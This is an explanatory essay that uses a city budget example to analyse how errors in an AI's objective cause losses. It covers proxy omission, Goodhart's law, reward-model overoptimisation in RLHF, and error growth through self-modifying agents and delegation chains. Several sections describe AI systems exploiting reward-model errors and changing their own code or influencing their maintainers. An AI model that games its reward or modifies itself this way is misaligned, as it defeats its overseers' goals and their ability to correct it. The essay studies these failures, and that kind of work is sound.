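The increase is fourfold because the error is squared. Because the squared error is then divided by wᵢ, the same error causes a larger loss on a small budget line than on a large one. Taking 0.05 from the clinics' weight and sharing it between the other two gave the loss of 0.5%. Taking 0.05 from flood defence instead, and sharing it in proportion, gives a loss of 0.9%.

The 2ε guarantee is far too pessimistic here. Suppose every use must get at least 10 units, since without a minimum the difference between U and W could be arbitrarily large. This difference then varies by about 0.18 across the allowed splits. Adding a constant to U changes none of the AI's choices, so we can centre the difference on zero, which makes ε 0.09. The guarantee then limits the city's loss to about 16% of its budget, but the actual loss is 0.5%. The guarantee is so loose because it must hold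 for welfare functions of every shape, whereas the calculation of the actual loss relies on this function having a smooth peak.

### When returns don't fall

Now suppose each unit spent on a use does as much good as the last:

W = 0.5x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.2x3

This might roughly describe a vaccination programme that is far from running out of people to vaccinate. The best split gives all 100 units to clinics, and any AI that puts the largest weight on clinics will do the same, however wrong its other weights are. The regret is therefore zero until the AI ranks another option above clinics, at which point it moves the whole budget to that option.

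A very small preference error can completely change the allocation when two uses are nearly equal in value. Suppose a unit is worth 0.35 at the clinics, 0.34 at the schools and 0.31 at flood defence. If the AI swaps the first two values, it gives all 100 units to the schools and none to the clinics, but the residents lose only 1 point out of 35. The AI's and the residents' value functions differ by at most 1 point on any split, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2. Someone comparing the two budgets line by line would think the AI had made a serious mistake, but the loss is small because a small error can only change the choice between allocations of nearly equal value.

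Only a larger error causes a large loss. The table again uses true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and shows each loss as a share of the budget.

| AI's weights (clinics, schools, flood defence) | Loss with falling returns | Loss with constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 0.38, 0.40, 0.22 | 3.1% | 40% |
| 0.624, 0.375, 0.001 | 59% | 0 |

In the third row, the AI now ranks schools just above clinics. With constant returns, it spends the whole budget on schools, and welfare drops from 50 to 30. The functions now differ by up to 12, so the guarantee allowed for a loss of up to 24. With falling returns, the same AI still funds all three uses, and the city loses 3.1%.

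### Forgetting flood defence

In the last row, the AI gives almost no weight to flood defence but keeps clinics and schools in nearly the right proportion to each other. It spends 0.1 units on flood defence instead of 20. With diminishing returns, this is as bad as losing 59% of the budget, even though clinics and schools both get more than they should. The extra 12.4 units for clinics do little good because clinics already had 50, while flood defence loses nearly all its units, including the first few, which do the most good.

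If the AI reduces the weight to one millionth, the loss reaches 90% of the budget. If the weight is exactly zero, the AI spends nothing on flood defence, and no increase in the total budget would make up for that. This is partly an artefact of the logarithm, under which a city with no flood defence is infinitely badly off. A more realistic welfare function would have a lower limit, but the loss could still be very large.

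With constant returns, omitting flood defence causes no loss, because the best budget doesn't fund it. But if the AI omitted the clinics, it would spend everything on schools and lose 40%.

### A general model of omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when an omission is certain to do harm. In their model, a human has to act through a robot. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human values, and more of any attribute is always better. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. A state is feasible only if a cost function C, which rises with every attribute, is zero or less. In the city, L is 3 and C is total spending minus 100.

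The human gives the robot a *proxy objective*, the goal it pursues in place of the true one. The proxy covers only J of the L attributes and increases with each of them. The robot starts from the present state and moves through feasible states until its proxy score reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the score forever if there is no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route.

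Their Theorem 1 states that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute omitted from its score is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose flood defence, an omitted attribute, still had some money in that state. The robot could move a little of it to clinics, which would raise its score because cutting flood defence leaves the score unchanged, so the state would not be final.

This does not yet prove that the human is worse off, since the gains elsewhere might be worth it. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which harm is guaranteed. If it holds, then for any welfare level u, however low, every proxy that omits something will eventually bring welfare down to u or below, as long as the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that for every u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u form a *compact* set. Roughly, this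 means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the cost limit or brings welfare below u. The condition is also necessary for the guarantee.

The proof again reallocates resources. Among all affordable states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score, because the set is compact. Starting from that state, the robot can reduce an omitted attribute, if its lower bound allows, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any affordable state worth at least u. A robot that maximises its proxy score must therefore end up in a state worth less than u, whatever search method it uses. This is *overoptimisation*, where the robot pursues a proxy past the point at which further gains on it reduce true welfare.

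Compactness is hard to check directly, so Proposition 1 gives a simpler test based on an attribute's *sensitivity*, meaning the welfare gained from slightly more of it divided by the resources this uses. The condition holds if:

- welfare and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- no attribute's sensitivity rises as the attribute grows, and each eventually approaches zero;
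- the cost of an extra unit never falls below some fixed positive amount.

The city's budget with falling returns passes this test. The sensitivity of each use is wᵢ/xᵢ, which shrinks towards zero as spending grows, and an extra unit always costs one unit. The model allows attributes to fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined, but the residents' welfare already falls without limit as flood defence approaches zero. Falling returns therefore help when the weights are slightly wrong but do harm when one is missing.

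With constant returns, the budget fails the test because the sensitivities never fall. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives an example in which omitting a good from the proxy does no harm. Welfare is x + 2y, x + y cannot exceed 5, and the proxy counts only y. Maximising y also maximises welfare, because each unit of y adds twice as much welfare as a unit of x.

### The recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate overoptimisation with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and quality is measurable at some expense, so these two go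 into the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happened with every other pair of attributes they tried.

Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so that the squares add up to 100 and welfare is 16. As the system raises the first pair and lowers the second, welfare increases to its maximum of 20, where all four equal 5. If the system continues until it maximizes its proxy score, revenue and quality reach about 7.07 each, the other two fall to zero, and welfare drops to 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

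This outcome is bad but much milder than the unlimited losses of Theorem 2. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing diversity below zero would consume resources instead of freeing them, so the omitted attributes stop at zero. The designers lose 5.9 points out of a possible 20, and the loss cannot grow further. It could be unlimited only if the omitted attributes could keep falling and free resources as they fell.

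### Do the goods compete?

The theorems depend on the robot being able to take resources from the omitted attribute and use them elsewhere. Many allocations are like this. A hospital bed that goes to one patient cannot go to another, an hour of a teacher's time goes to one class, and a city that spends more of its budget on one service has less for the rest.

A small preference error may do little harm when giving a resource to one recipient takes nothing from the others, as when a school gets access to a digital textbook. A hospital with empty beds can admit a patient without turning anyone away, so a triage system that undervalues some group of patients might do little harm in a quiet week but a lot in a flu epidemic. Sometimes a good that the AI's preferences omit even benefits from its efforts, as when a system that schedules cleaning to prevent infections also makes the wards more pleasant.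 But Neth points out that two attributes that rise together in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once an AI optimises one of them, because it will eventually find ways to get more of that one by sacrificing the other.

### How far can the omitted good fall?

Theorem 2 also requires that the omitted good can fall far enough. Neth makes this one of his main objections and illustrates it with a small example. Welfare is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If both started at 3, welfare falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25. The condition in Theorem 2 holds in both cases, but the damage is limited because beauty cannot go below zero.

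Neth also objects that the condition is too strict because no welfare function with a worst possible level can satisfy it. Overoptimisation can harm people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted good is above its minimum today and every feasible state that puts this good at its minimum is worse than today. If it holds, then by Theorem 1 optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

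A legal minimum on spending can prevent a large loss. Suppose an AI gives flood defence no weight at all, but the law requires the city to spend a certain amount on it. The AI spends exactly the minimum and divides the rest correctly between clinics and schools.

| Legal minimum for flood defence (units) | Loss, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 13% |
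| 10 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 0 |

For comparison, splitting the budget evenly three ways loses 6.7%. If the city does that now, then with a minimum of 5 units Actual Balance holds, and the AI makes the residents worse off. With a minimum of 10, Actual Balance doesn't hold, and the residents do better with an AI that gives floods no weight than with the current budget. The minimum doesn't have to be right to be useful, but one as high as 40 would cause a loss of about 9% even if the AI's weights were perfect.

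But the rule must protect what people value. A minimum staffing level on a hospital ward protects patients fairly directly, whereas a minimum spend on flood defence only ensures that money is spent under that heading. An AI that cared only about clinics and schools would have no reason to spend it well. It might even build a clinic car park and count it as flood defence because it drains into the river. Many of the goods that people are likely to leave out of the objective, such as the well-being of a community, are hard to write into a law for the same reason they were hard to put into the objective.

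### Does the optimisation run to the end?

The theorems describe where the robot ends up but, as Neth stresses, not how soon it gets there. The timing matters a great deal in the recommender example, where the proxy score starts at 2 and ends at about 14.1. Welfare peaks when the score is 10 and falls below its starting level of 16 only once the score passes 14. If revenue and quality rise together, the designers are therefore worse off than at the start only during about the last 1% of the gain in the proxy.

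Other constraints would give other percentages, but the first improvements on an incomplete objective are often real. An organisation that can move only a few per cent of its budget each year may take a long time to reach the point where further changes do harm, and it may notice the trouble on the way. A computer dividing a fixed budget among three uses gets there immediately, because the best split according to its weights is simple to calculate. The assumption that a system fully optimises its objective is least realistic for large, messy problems, where present systems can't find the extreme solutions. The protection this limitation provides would weaken as the systems improved.

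Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make this dependence on capability explicit. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wanted. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two. They then prove that a capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its objective carries enough information about what people want, and that the amount needed is at least

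(1/p) × [t ln(t/q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

Here t is the threshold, q is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The bracket is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now between two pairs of proportions. If t is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the designers need to supply at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

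Much of this comes from an assumption that the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the value of one group still tells the agent nothing about the value of another. The city's budget is at the other extreme, because three weights determine the value of every possible split. Most real decisions are somewhere in between, and it is hard to say where. The paper also shows that, under a mild condition, some objective carrying very little information will still improve on the harmless baseline if the agent pursues it gently enough. An incomplete objective that would be dangerous for a strong optimiser to pursue can therefore still be useful to a weak one.

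### Is the weight exactly zero?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern proxies that ignore some attributes completely. Giving every attribute some weight avoids this omission, and it helps if the weight is reasonable. An AI with a weight of 0.05 on flood defence, a quarter of the true value, spends 5 units on it if the other weights are in the right proportion. The city then loses 13%, just as it would with a legal minimum of 5. But the loss changes continuously as the weight approaches zero, so a very small weight still leaves a large loss, such as 59% with a weight of 0.001.

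Cross and colleagues prove that an AI whose objective includes every attribute but trades them off wrongly wastes nothing, so it always ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. But their Theorem 6.1 shows that for any point on the frontier, however little people value it, some objective that rises with every attribute would lead the AI there. In their example, a restaurant's AI buys ingredients and cooks, and its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some versions of this objective, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether.

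This fits with the earlier finding that slightly wrong weights cause little loss, because the theorem allows the trade-offs to be wrong by any amount. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such harmful objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. With falling returns, a large loss always means that some use is getting far less than its proper share, so a council reviewing an AI's budget should look hardest at the smallest lines and at any need that has no line at all.

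## Why can an objective that tests well fail once it is optimised?

Developers usually test a proxy objective by comparing its scores with people's judgments on a sample of typical options. A good result is only weak evidence about the option an agent will choose, because the agent picks the highest-scoring option rather than a typical one. An option can score highest because it is good, because the proxy overrates it, or both, so the top score tends to be inflated.

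### The best of 1,000 proposals

Suppose a city has 1,000 project proposals and can fund one. Their true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds lie between −1 and 1. The best proposal is worth 3.24 on average. An AI scores every proposal, and the city funds the one with the highest score.

Suppose the first AI's score is the true value plus a normal error with standard deviation 0.5. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118, so the top score averages 1.118 × 3.24 = 3.62. On average, 1/1.25, or 80%, of a score is real value, so the winner is worth 2.90 and the residents lose 0.34 compared with the best proposal's average of 3.24. The winner's score is too high by 0.72 on average, although the errors across all 1,000 proposals average zero.

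A second AI scores nearly everything exactly, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overrating any given proposal by 10. Its average error is 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the first AI, so it is forty times smaller. Its scores also correlate more closely with true value (0.95 against 0.89). A test on typical proposals would favour it, yet its choices are much worse:

- In 37% of cases (0.999 to the power of 1,000), it overrates nothing and picks the best proposal, worth 3.24.
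- In the other 63%, it picks an overrated proposal with a score of around 10. The mistake has nothing to do with quality, so this proposal is worth only 0.28 on average. (It would be exactly 0, but sometimes there are several overrated proposals and the AI picks the best of them.)

The overall average is 1.37. If the AI always overrated exactly one proposal in each 1,000, the average would be 0, and the city would do no better than by drawing lots.

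| Number of proposals | Value of the best | First AI's choice | Second AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

With 10 or 100 proposals, the second AI does better. With 1,000 it does far worse, because the larger pool probably contains one of its rare mistakes. With 10,000, the pool contains about ten such mistakes and the AI picks the best of them, so its result matches the one for ten proposals.

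### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the law mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error, keep only the share α of options that score highest on the proxy, and examine what happens to the true goal as α shrinks towards zero.

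The answer depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A normal error has a light tail: errors above six standard deviations are more than a million times rarer than errors above three. With a *power-law* error, doubling the size makes it rarer by the same factor every time, for example eight. This is a heavy tail, which in the usual definition falls more slowly than any exponential curve. (The second AI's error never exceeds 10, so it isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense. It does the same kind of damage because 10 is enormous compared with the true values.)

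El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The correlation between score and goal among the remaining options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If the error's spread is a tenth of the goal's, the scores stay informative until only about one option in 5 × 10²¹ remains.

Now suppose the goal can only lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the error follows an exponential distribution. Exponential errors that exceed a given level do so by the same average amount, whatever the level. Once the cut-off score is above 1, raising it therefore removes good and bad options in equal proportion. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal among the remaining options rises to 0.90 and stays there. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the *weak* Goodhart's law, where further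 optimisation is useless but harmless.

A power-law error on the same goal produces the *strong* form, where further optimisation does harm. The average goal rises, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the value of a random pick. This happens because the higher the threshold a power-law error has to pass, the further it exceeds that threshold on average. Say the cut-off is 3 and doubling an error makes it eight times rarer. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and the errors that pass average 3, giving an average score of 4. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 3, and the errors that pass average 4.5, which is also its average score. So among the options that pass the cut-off, the worse ones have higher scores on average.

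How well a proxy works under optimisation depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's. If a few options are vastly better than the rest and the error has the lighter tail, extreme scores come mostly from extreme value, and the proxy becomes almost perfect for the highest-scoring options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when the error might have a heavy tail. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping fewer than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would rule out most uses of a ranking, and they are too strict for many cases. With normal errors, picking the single best of 1,000 options worked well at a correlation of 0.89. In an example where the goal also followed a power law, selection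 became harmful only when it kept about one option in four million, although the rough limit was one in 256.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender system. Each piece of content is a number, and the system moves its next recommendation up or down according to what the user asks for. The user's requests, in turn, drift towards what the system has already shown. The proxy gives the user's original taste ten times too much weight, so it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best version scored 56,539 on true satisfaction, but the version that the proxy ranked first scored 986, less than 2% of that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat such a simple model as strong evidence about real platforms, but it does show how a test on old data can mislead when the system has since changed its users.

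### When the error depends on the goal

Errors in a real proxy are rarely independent of the goal. A proposal with an excellent grant writer may be both better than average and overrated, and a desperate applicant may exaggerate more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. They prove that selecting for the proxy then pushes the goal towards minus infinity.

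Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence and change the terminology. They call the law *benign* when the proxy stops being informative at its highest values but the goal still goes to its maximum, as with independent normal errors. The law is *weak* when the goal cannot rise past some level below its maximum, and *strong* only when the goal falls to its minimum. The earlier example in which the goal returned to 0.5 is weak by these definitions, although the 2024 paper called it strong.

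If the goal and the error are jointly normal, Goodhart's law remains benign as long as the goal varies more than the error, even when the two are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi count a positive relationship between them as harmful to the goal, because a given score then contains less real value. But an agent that takes the best of 1,000 options selects by rank, and a positive relationship can improve its choice. If the first AI's errors had a correlation of 0.4 with true value, its choice would be worth 3.03, compared with 2.90 if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of −0.4, it would be worth 2.81.

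Their other example combines an exponential goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Here the law is strong, and the goal falls towards zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. But this comparison also holds the cut-off score fixed, and fewer options pass the same cut-off when the tail is lighter. If we compare equal shares of options instead, the difference disappears at the extreme. With tail shapes of 3 and 4 on their scale, and a smallest possible error of 1, the top one in a million options have an average goal of about one millionth with both tails. Heavy tails are still the problem, but making them slightly lighter makes no difference here.

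### What a low test error guarantees

In practice the proxy is often a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's judgments to score an AI's answers or actions. Developers then train the AI to earn high scores. This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) and is a standard method for training chatbots. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* when a low average error in the reward model guarantees that the trained AI has low regret. They express the error as a share ε of the range of true rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 (the best possible behaviour) to 1 (the worst).

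There is such a guarantee. If the data gives every option some chance of appearing, then a small enough ε keeps regret below any limit L. For a single choice, it is enough that

ε < 0.71 × (probability of the least-covered option) × L

With 1,000 equally covered proposals and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00007, or 0.007% of the range between the best and worst proposals. No one could loosen this bound by more than a factor of about 1.4. The second AI's average error was around 0.15% of the range, some twenty times too large. A chatbot can write far more answers than anyone could judge, so the required error for its rarest answers is practically zero.

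Developers normally decide in advance what test error, ε, they will accept. Fluri and colleagues prove that this can fail for any fixed ε above zero. Suppose some bad behaviour uses only options that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then score everything else perfectly, give these options the highest scores and still pass. An AI that optimises the reward model will choose them. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the options stay just as rare.

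Sometimes no choice of data helps either. If ε is 1% and there are 100 bad behaviours with no options in common, at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any dataset. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. It could answer them in countless styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and the training data can't cover them all. The reward model might rate one of these styles highly without a visible effect on its average error.

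These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri's summary acknowledges that neural networks often do much better than the worst case, and it does not establish how many real failures have this cause.

### Penalties for leaving the base model

Developers try to keep an AI's answers close to the kind its reward model scores reliably. In RLHF, they usually do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained AI's answers and those of the base model it started from. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gave an early account of when this works.

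Relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit if true value has no upper limit, is independent of the error, and both have light tails. But if the error has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more useful than it. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

Suppose the base model gives an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and we change it to give such an answer with probability 1/t but otherwise behave as before. The average reward rises by about 1.5. The divergence from the base model is only about 0.013 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty for exploiting mistakes in the reward model shrinks as the mistakes get larger. If rewards were normally distributed, the same change at t = 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 500, because the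 base model would almost never give such an answer.

The light-tailed result requires the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a proxy that scores very good and very bad options exactly and adds error only to middling ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The error is normal and averages zero at every true value. Even so, the highest scores go to middling options with large positive errors, because these are much more common than excellent options. The paper gives the value of the selected options as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling options, though it finds nothing better than those.

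Fluri and colleagues also reach a mixed conclusion about *regularisation*, the general term for such penalties. If the data covers every option and the test error is small enough, a penalised AI will do better than the base model, unless the base model was already the best choice under that penalty. But for any fixed test error and penalty strength, the AI can still choose a very bad answer if the base model gives that answer a low enough probability. If an answer is a thousand times rarer, it has a thousandth of the weight in the test, but always choosing it adds only about 7 to the divergence, because divergence grows with the logarithm of rarity. The reward model can therefore overrate a rare answer by enough to outweigh the penalty and still pass the test.

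### What reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best example they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13.

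That is reassuring about the scores, but earlier experiments had found that optimising small reward models eventually reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors depend on true value, so that answers with inflated scores also tend to be bad.

More recently, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found the same decline in *Best-of-Tails*. They had small language models answer each mathematics or multiple-choice question up to 1,024 times, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. The city chooses among proposals in the same way. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers could check the true quality of the chosen answers directly. As the number of attempts grew, quality rose at first and then typically fell, even as the reward model's score kept rising.

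Hsu and colleagues also estimated the upper tail of the scores for each of 500 prompts, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. Because their scores cannot exceed 1, a "heavy" tail here means that many answers score near the maximum, so the finding doesn't contradict the 2024 measurements. It does suggest that a single assessment of a reward model can hide large differences between prompts.

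Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models often still look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they created them by raising a small reward model's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping the sign. At the power of 8, an answer that scored twice as much as another then scores 256 times as much. The order of the answers stays the same, so a test of whether the reward model prefers the right answer in each pair would give the same result.

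Training did change, because it depends on average scores as well as their order. The researchers used a stronger reward model to rate the AI's answers. With the usual penalty, the ratings rose at first and then fell sharply. With a penalty based on *Rényi divergence*, which more heavily penalises making a few rare answers far more likely, they rose and then levelled off. But because the ratings came from a reward model, the experiment can't establish that people would have agreed with them. The researchers also trained against a newer reward model that earlier work had found could give high scores to nonsense.

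All of these reward models are open and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to those behind leading commercial systems. A more basic difficulty is that the theorems concern the tail of the error, which nobody can measure without knowing the true values. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers therefore cannot know in advance at what point optimisation becomes harmful, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. They also consider the strong form a plausible default for such systems, but this goes beyond the evidence because the theorems they rely on cover only a few particular distributions. Their first claim seems right for goals such as a community's well-being. For mathematics questions, Hsu and colleagues showed that researchers can at least find the turning point by experiment.

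### What a tester should sample

A tester should look mainly at the options that the agent would choose. Suppose scoring a proposal is quick but finding out its true value takes weeks. If the city checks 100 random proposals, it has only a 10% chance of catching the second AI overrating one. If it gives the AI 1,000 proposals and checks only the one it chooses, the chance is 63%. Doing this with five separate batches raises the chance to 99% and takes only five careful checks.

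The agent has to search as hard in the test as it will in use. An agent that picks the highest-rated of 100 proposals in a trial will choose an overrated one about 10% of the time, but when it picks from 10,000, it will do so almost every time. If the agent's choices change the people or the market it deals with, the test also has to include those changes, so records from before the agent was introduced are not enough.

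Checking winners reveals the mistakes that this agent exploits. After developers correct them, the same search may find others, so the new winners need checking too. The method also needs someone who can recognise a bad winner. Checking the answer to a maths problem takes minutes, but a city may not learn the true value of a flood barrier until there is a flood.

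## How do small errors build up across repeated and chained decisions?

The city's AI will draw up a budget every year, pass parts of the work to other AI agents and deal with agents that serve other people. A preference error that reduces welfare by 1% in one decision may still reduce it by 1% after a thousand decisions, or it may eliminate nearly all of it, depending on how each decision affects the next.

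### The same error every year

Suppose the residents' welfare in any year is between 0 and 1, and the AI's utility function differs from theirs by at most ε each year, whatever has happened before. The AI discounts the future by a factor γ, so next year's welfare counts γ times as much as this year's, the year after counts γ² times as much, and so on. The best possible total is then

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

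The yearly errors add up in the same way. For any long-term plan, the AI's total and the residents' total differ by at most ε + εγ + εγ² + …, or ε/(1 − γ). As with a single decision, the residents lose at most twice this difference:

2ε/(1 − γ)

This bound comes from Tětek and colleagues. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the residents lose at most 2 out of a possible 100. If γ is 0.999, they lose at most 20 out of a possible 1,000. The maximum loss grows as more of the future counts, but it stays at 2% of the possible total.

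Because the bound compares whole plans, it includes the effects of early choices on later ones. But it holds only if no year can be worth more than 1, so it doesn't cover stakes that keep growing. For example, if a pension manager's slightly wrong view of risk reduces a saver's annual return from 5% to 4.5%, she has about 0.5% less after one year and 17% less after 40 years. The bound also requires the error to stay below ε in every situation that the AI's earlier choices lead to.

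Repeated decisions also provide evidence for correcting a steady error. Suppose the clinics' share is 10 points too high on average, but a later estimate of the error in any single decision is uncertain by about 20 points. The average over 16 decisions is uncertain by only 5 points, so the bias starts to become detectable. An AI that decides on 100 repair grants a month would make 16 decisions within a week, while an AI that sets one budget a year would take 16 years.

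### Agents that change themselves

An AI may be able to change how it makes future decisions, for example by editing its own code or influencing the people who maintain it. Tětek and colleagues ask whether small errors can grow through such changes.

A preference error alone does not grow in their model. A perfectly optimising AI uses its present utility function to judge every possible later version of itself, so it never accepts a change it expects to be worse by that function. The loss at any later date is still at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

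Imperfect optimisation is more dangerous. Suppose an AI's plan in year 1 is worth at most ε less than the best plan. (Here ε is a loss in the discounted total, not an error about one year.) If its behaviour from year t onwards loses δ, measured from that year, the loss measured from year 1 is only γ^(t−1) × δ. The limit in year 1 therefore allows

δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

The right-hand side grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the loss can reach its maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, out of a maximum loss of 100, the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps. An AI that worked perfectly for 460 steps and then never did anything useful again would lose only about 1 point when measured from the start. With γ at 0.9, an initial loss of 1% can become a total loss after about 44 steps. That would take about 44 years for a yearly budget, but less than an hour for an agent that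 takes a step every minute.

This limit is also only an average over possible futures. An AI might accept a change that would ruin everything in a one-in-10,000 flood, because the expected loss is only 0.01 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues give a similar example, but in theirs the failure follows the likely event. That would break their own assumption, so they seem to have swapped the likely and rare events.

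The exponential result assumes that the AI can modify itself in any way at any time, that it neither likes nor dislikes modification for its own sake, and that nobody corrects it. The result is also a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly.

The loss does not build up if every new version, like the first, must choose a plan within ε of the best plan *from its own starting date*. The loss then never exceeds ε. A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong preferences meets a standard of this kind automatically, so its performance does not deteriorate. Enforcing the standard on other agents would require a way to evaluate each new version's long-term plans, which may be no easier than evaluating the first version's.

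### Chains of sub-agents

The city's AI may delegate the schools budget to a second agent, which delegates school transport to a third. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, studied this kind of delegation in companies. He defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every hand-off and nothing restores what is lost, the fraction that survives h hand-offs is α^h.

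| Carried out at each hand-off | After 5 hand-offs | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Six levels have five hand-offs between them, because the top level receives no instructions. Short chains in the middle row lose slightly less than 5% per hand-off, and the total loss approaches 100% as chains get longer.

Williamson expected this loss even when everyone shares the same goals, because messages change as people pass them on. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which a drawing of an owl was passed along a line of 18 people, each copying the previous person's version. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. Different goals add to the loss, so in a chain of agents that each have a small preference error, both the changed messages and the preference errors contribute to it.

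Marris and Mueller disputed the model in 1980, arguing that effective monitoring could offset the errors. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts their objection and rejects it, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true if each person sees only the previous person's version. But it is easy to give every AI agent in a chain the city's original instructions along with the latest message. An agent that reads the original can restore what earlier agents lost, so the losses need not multiply.

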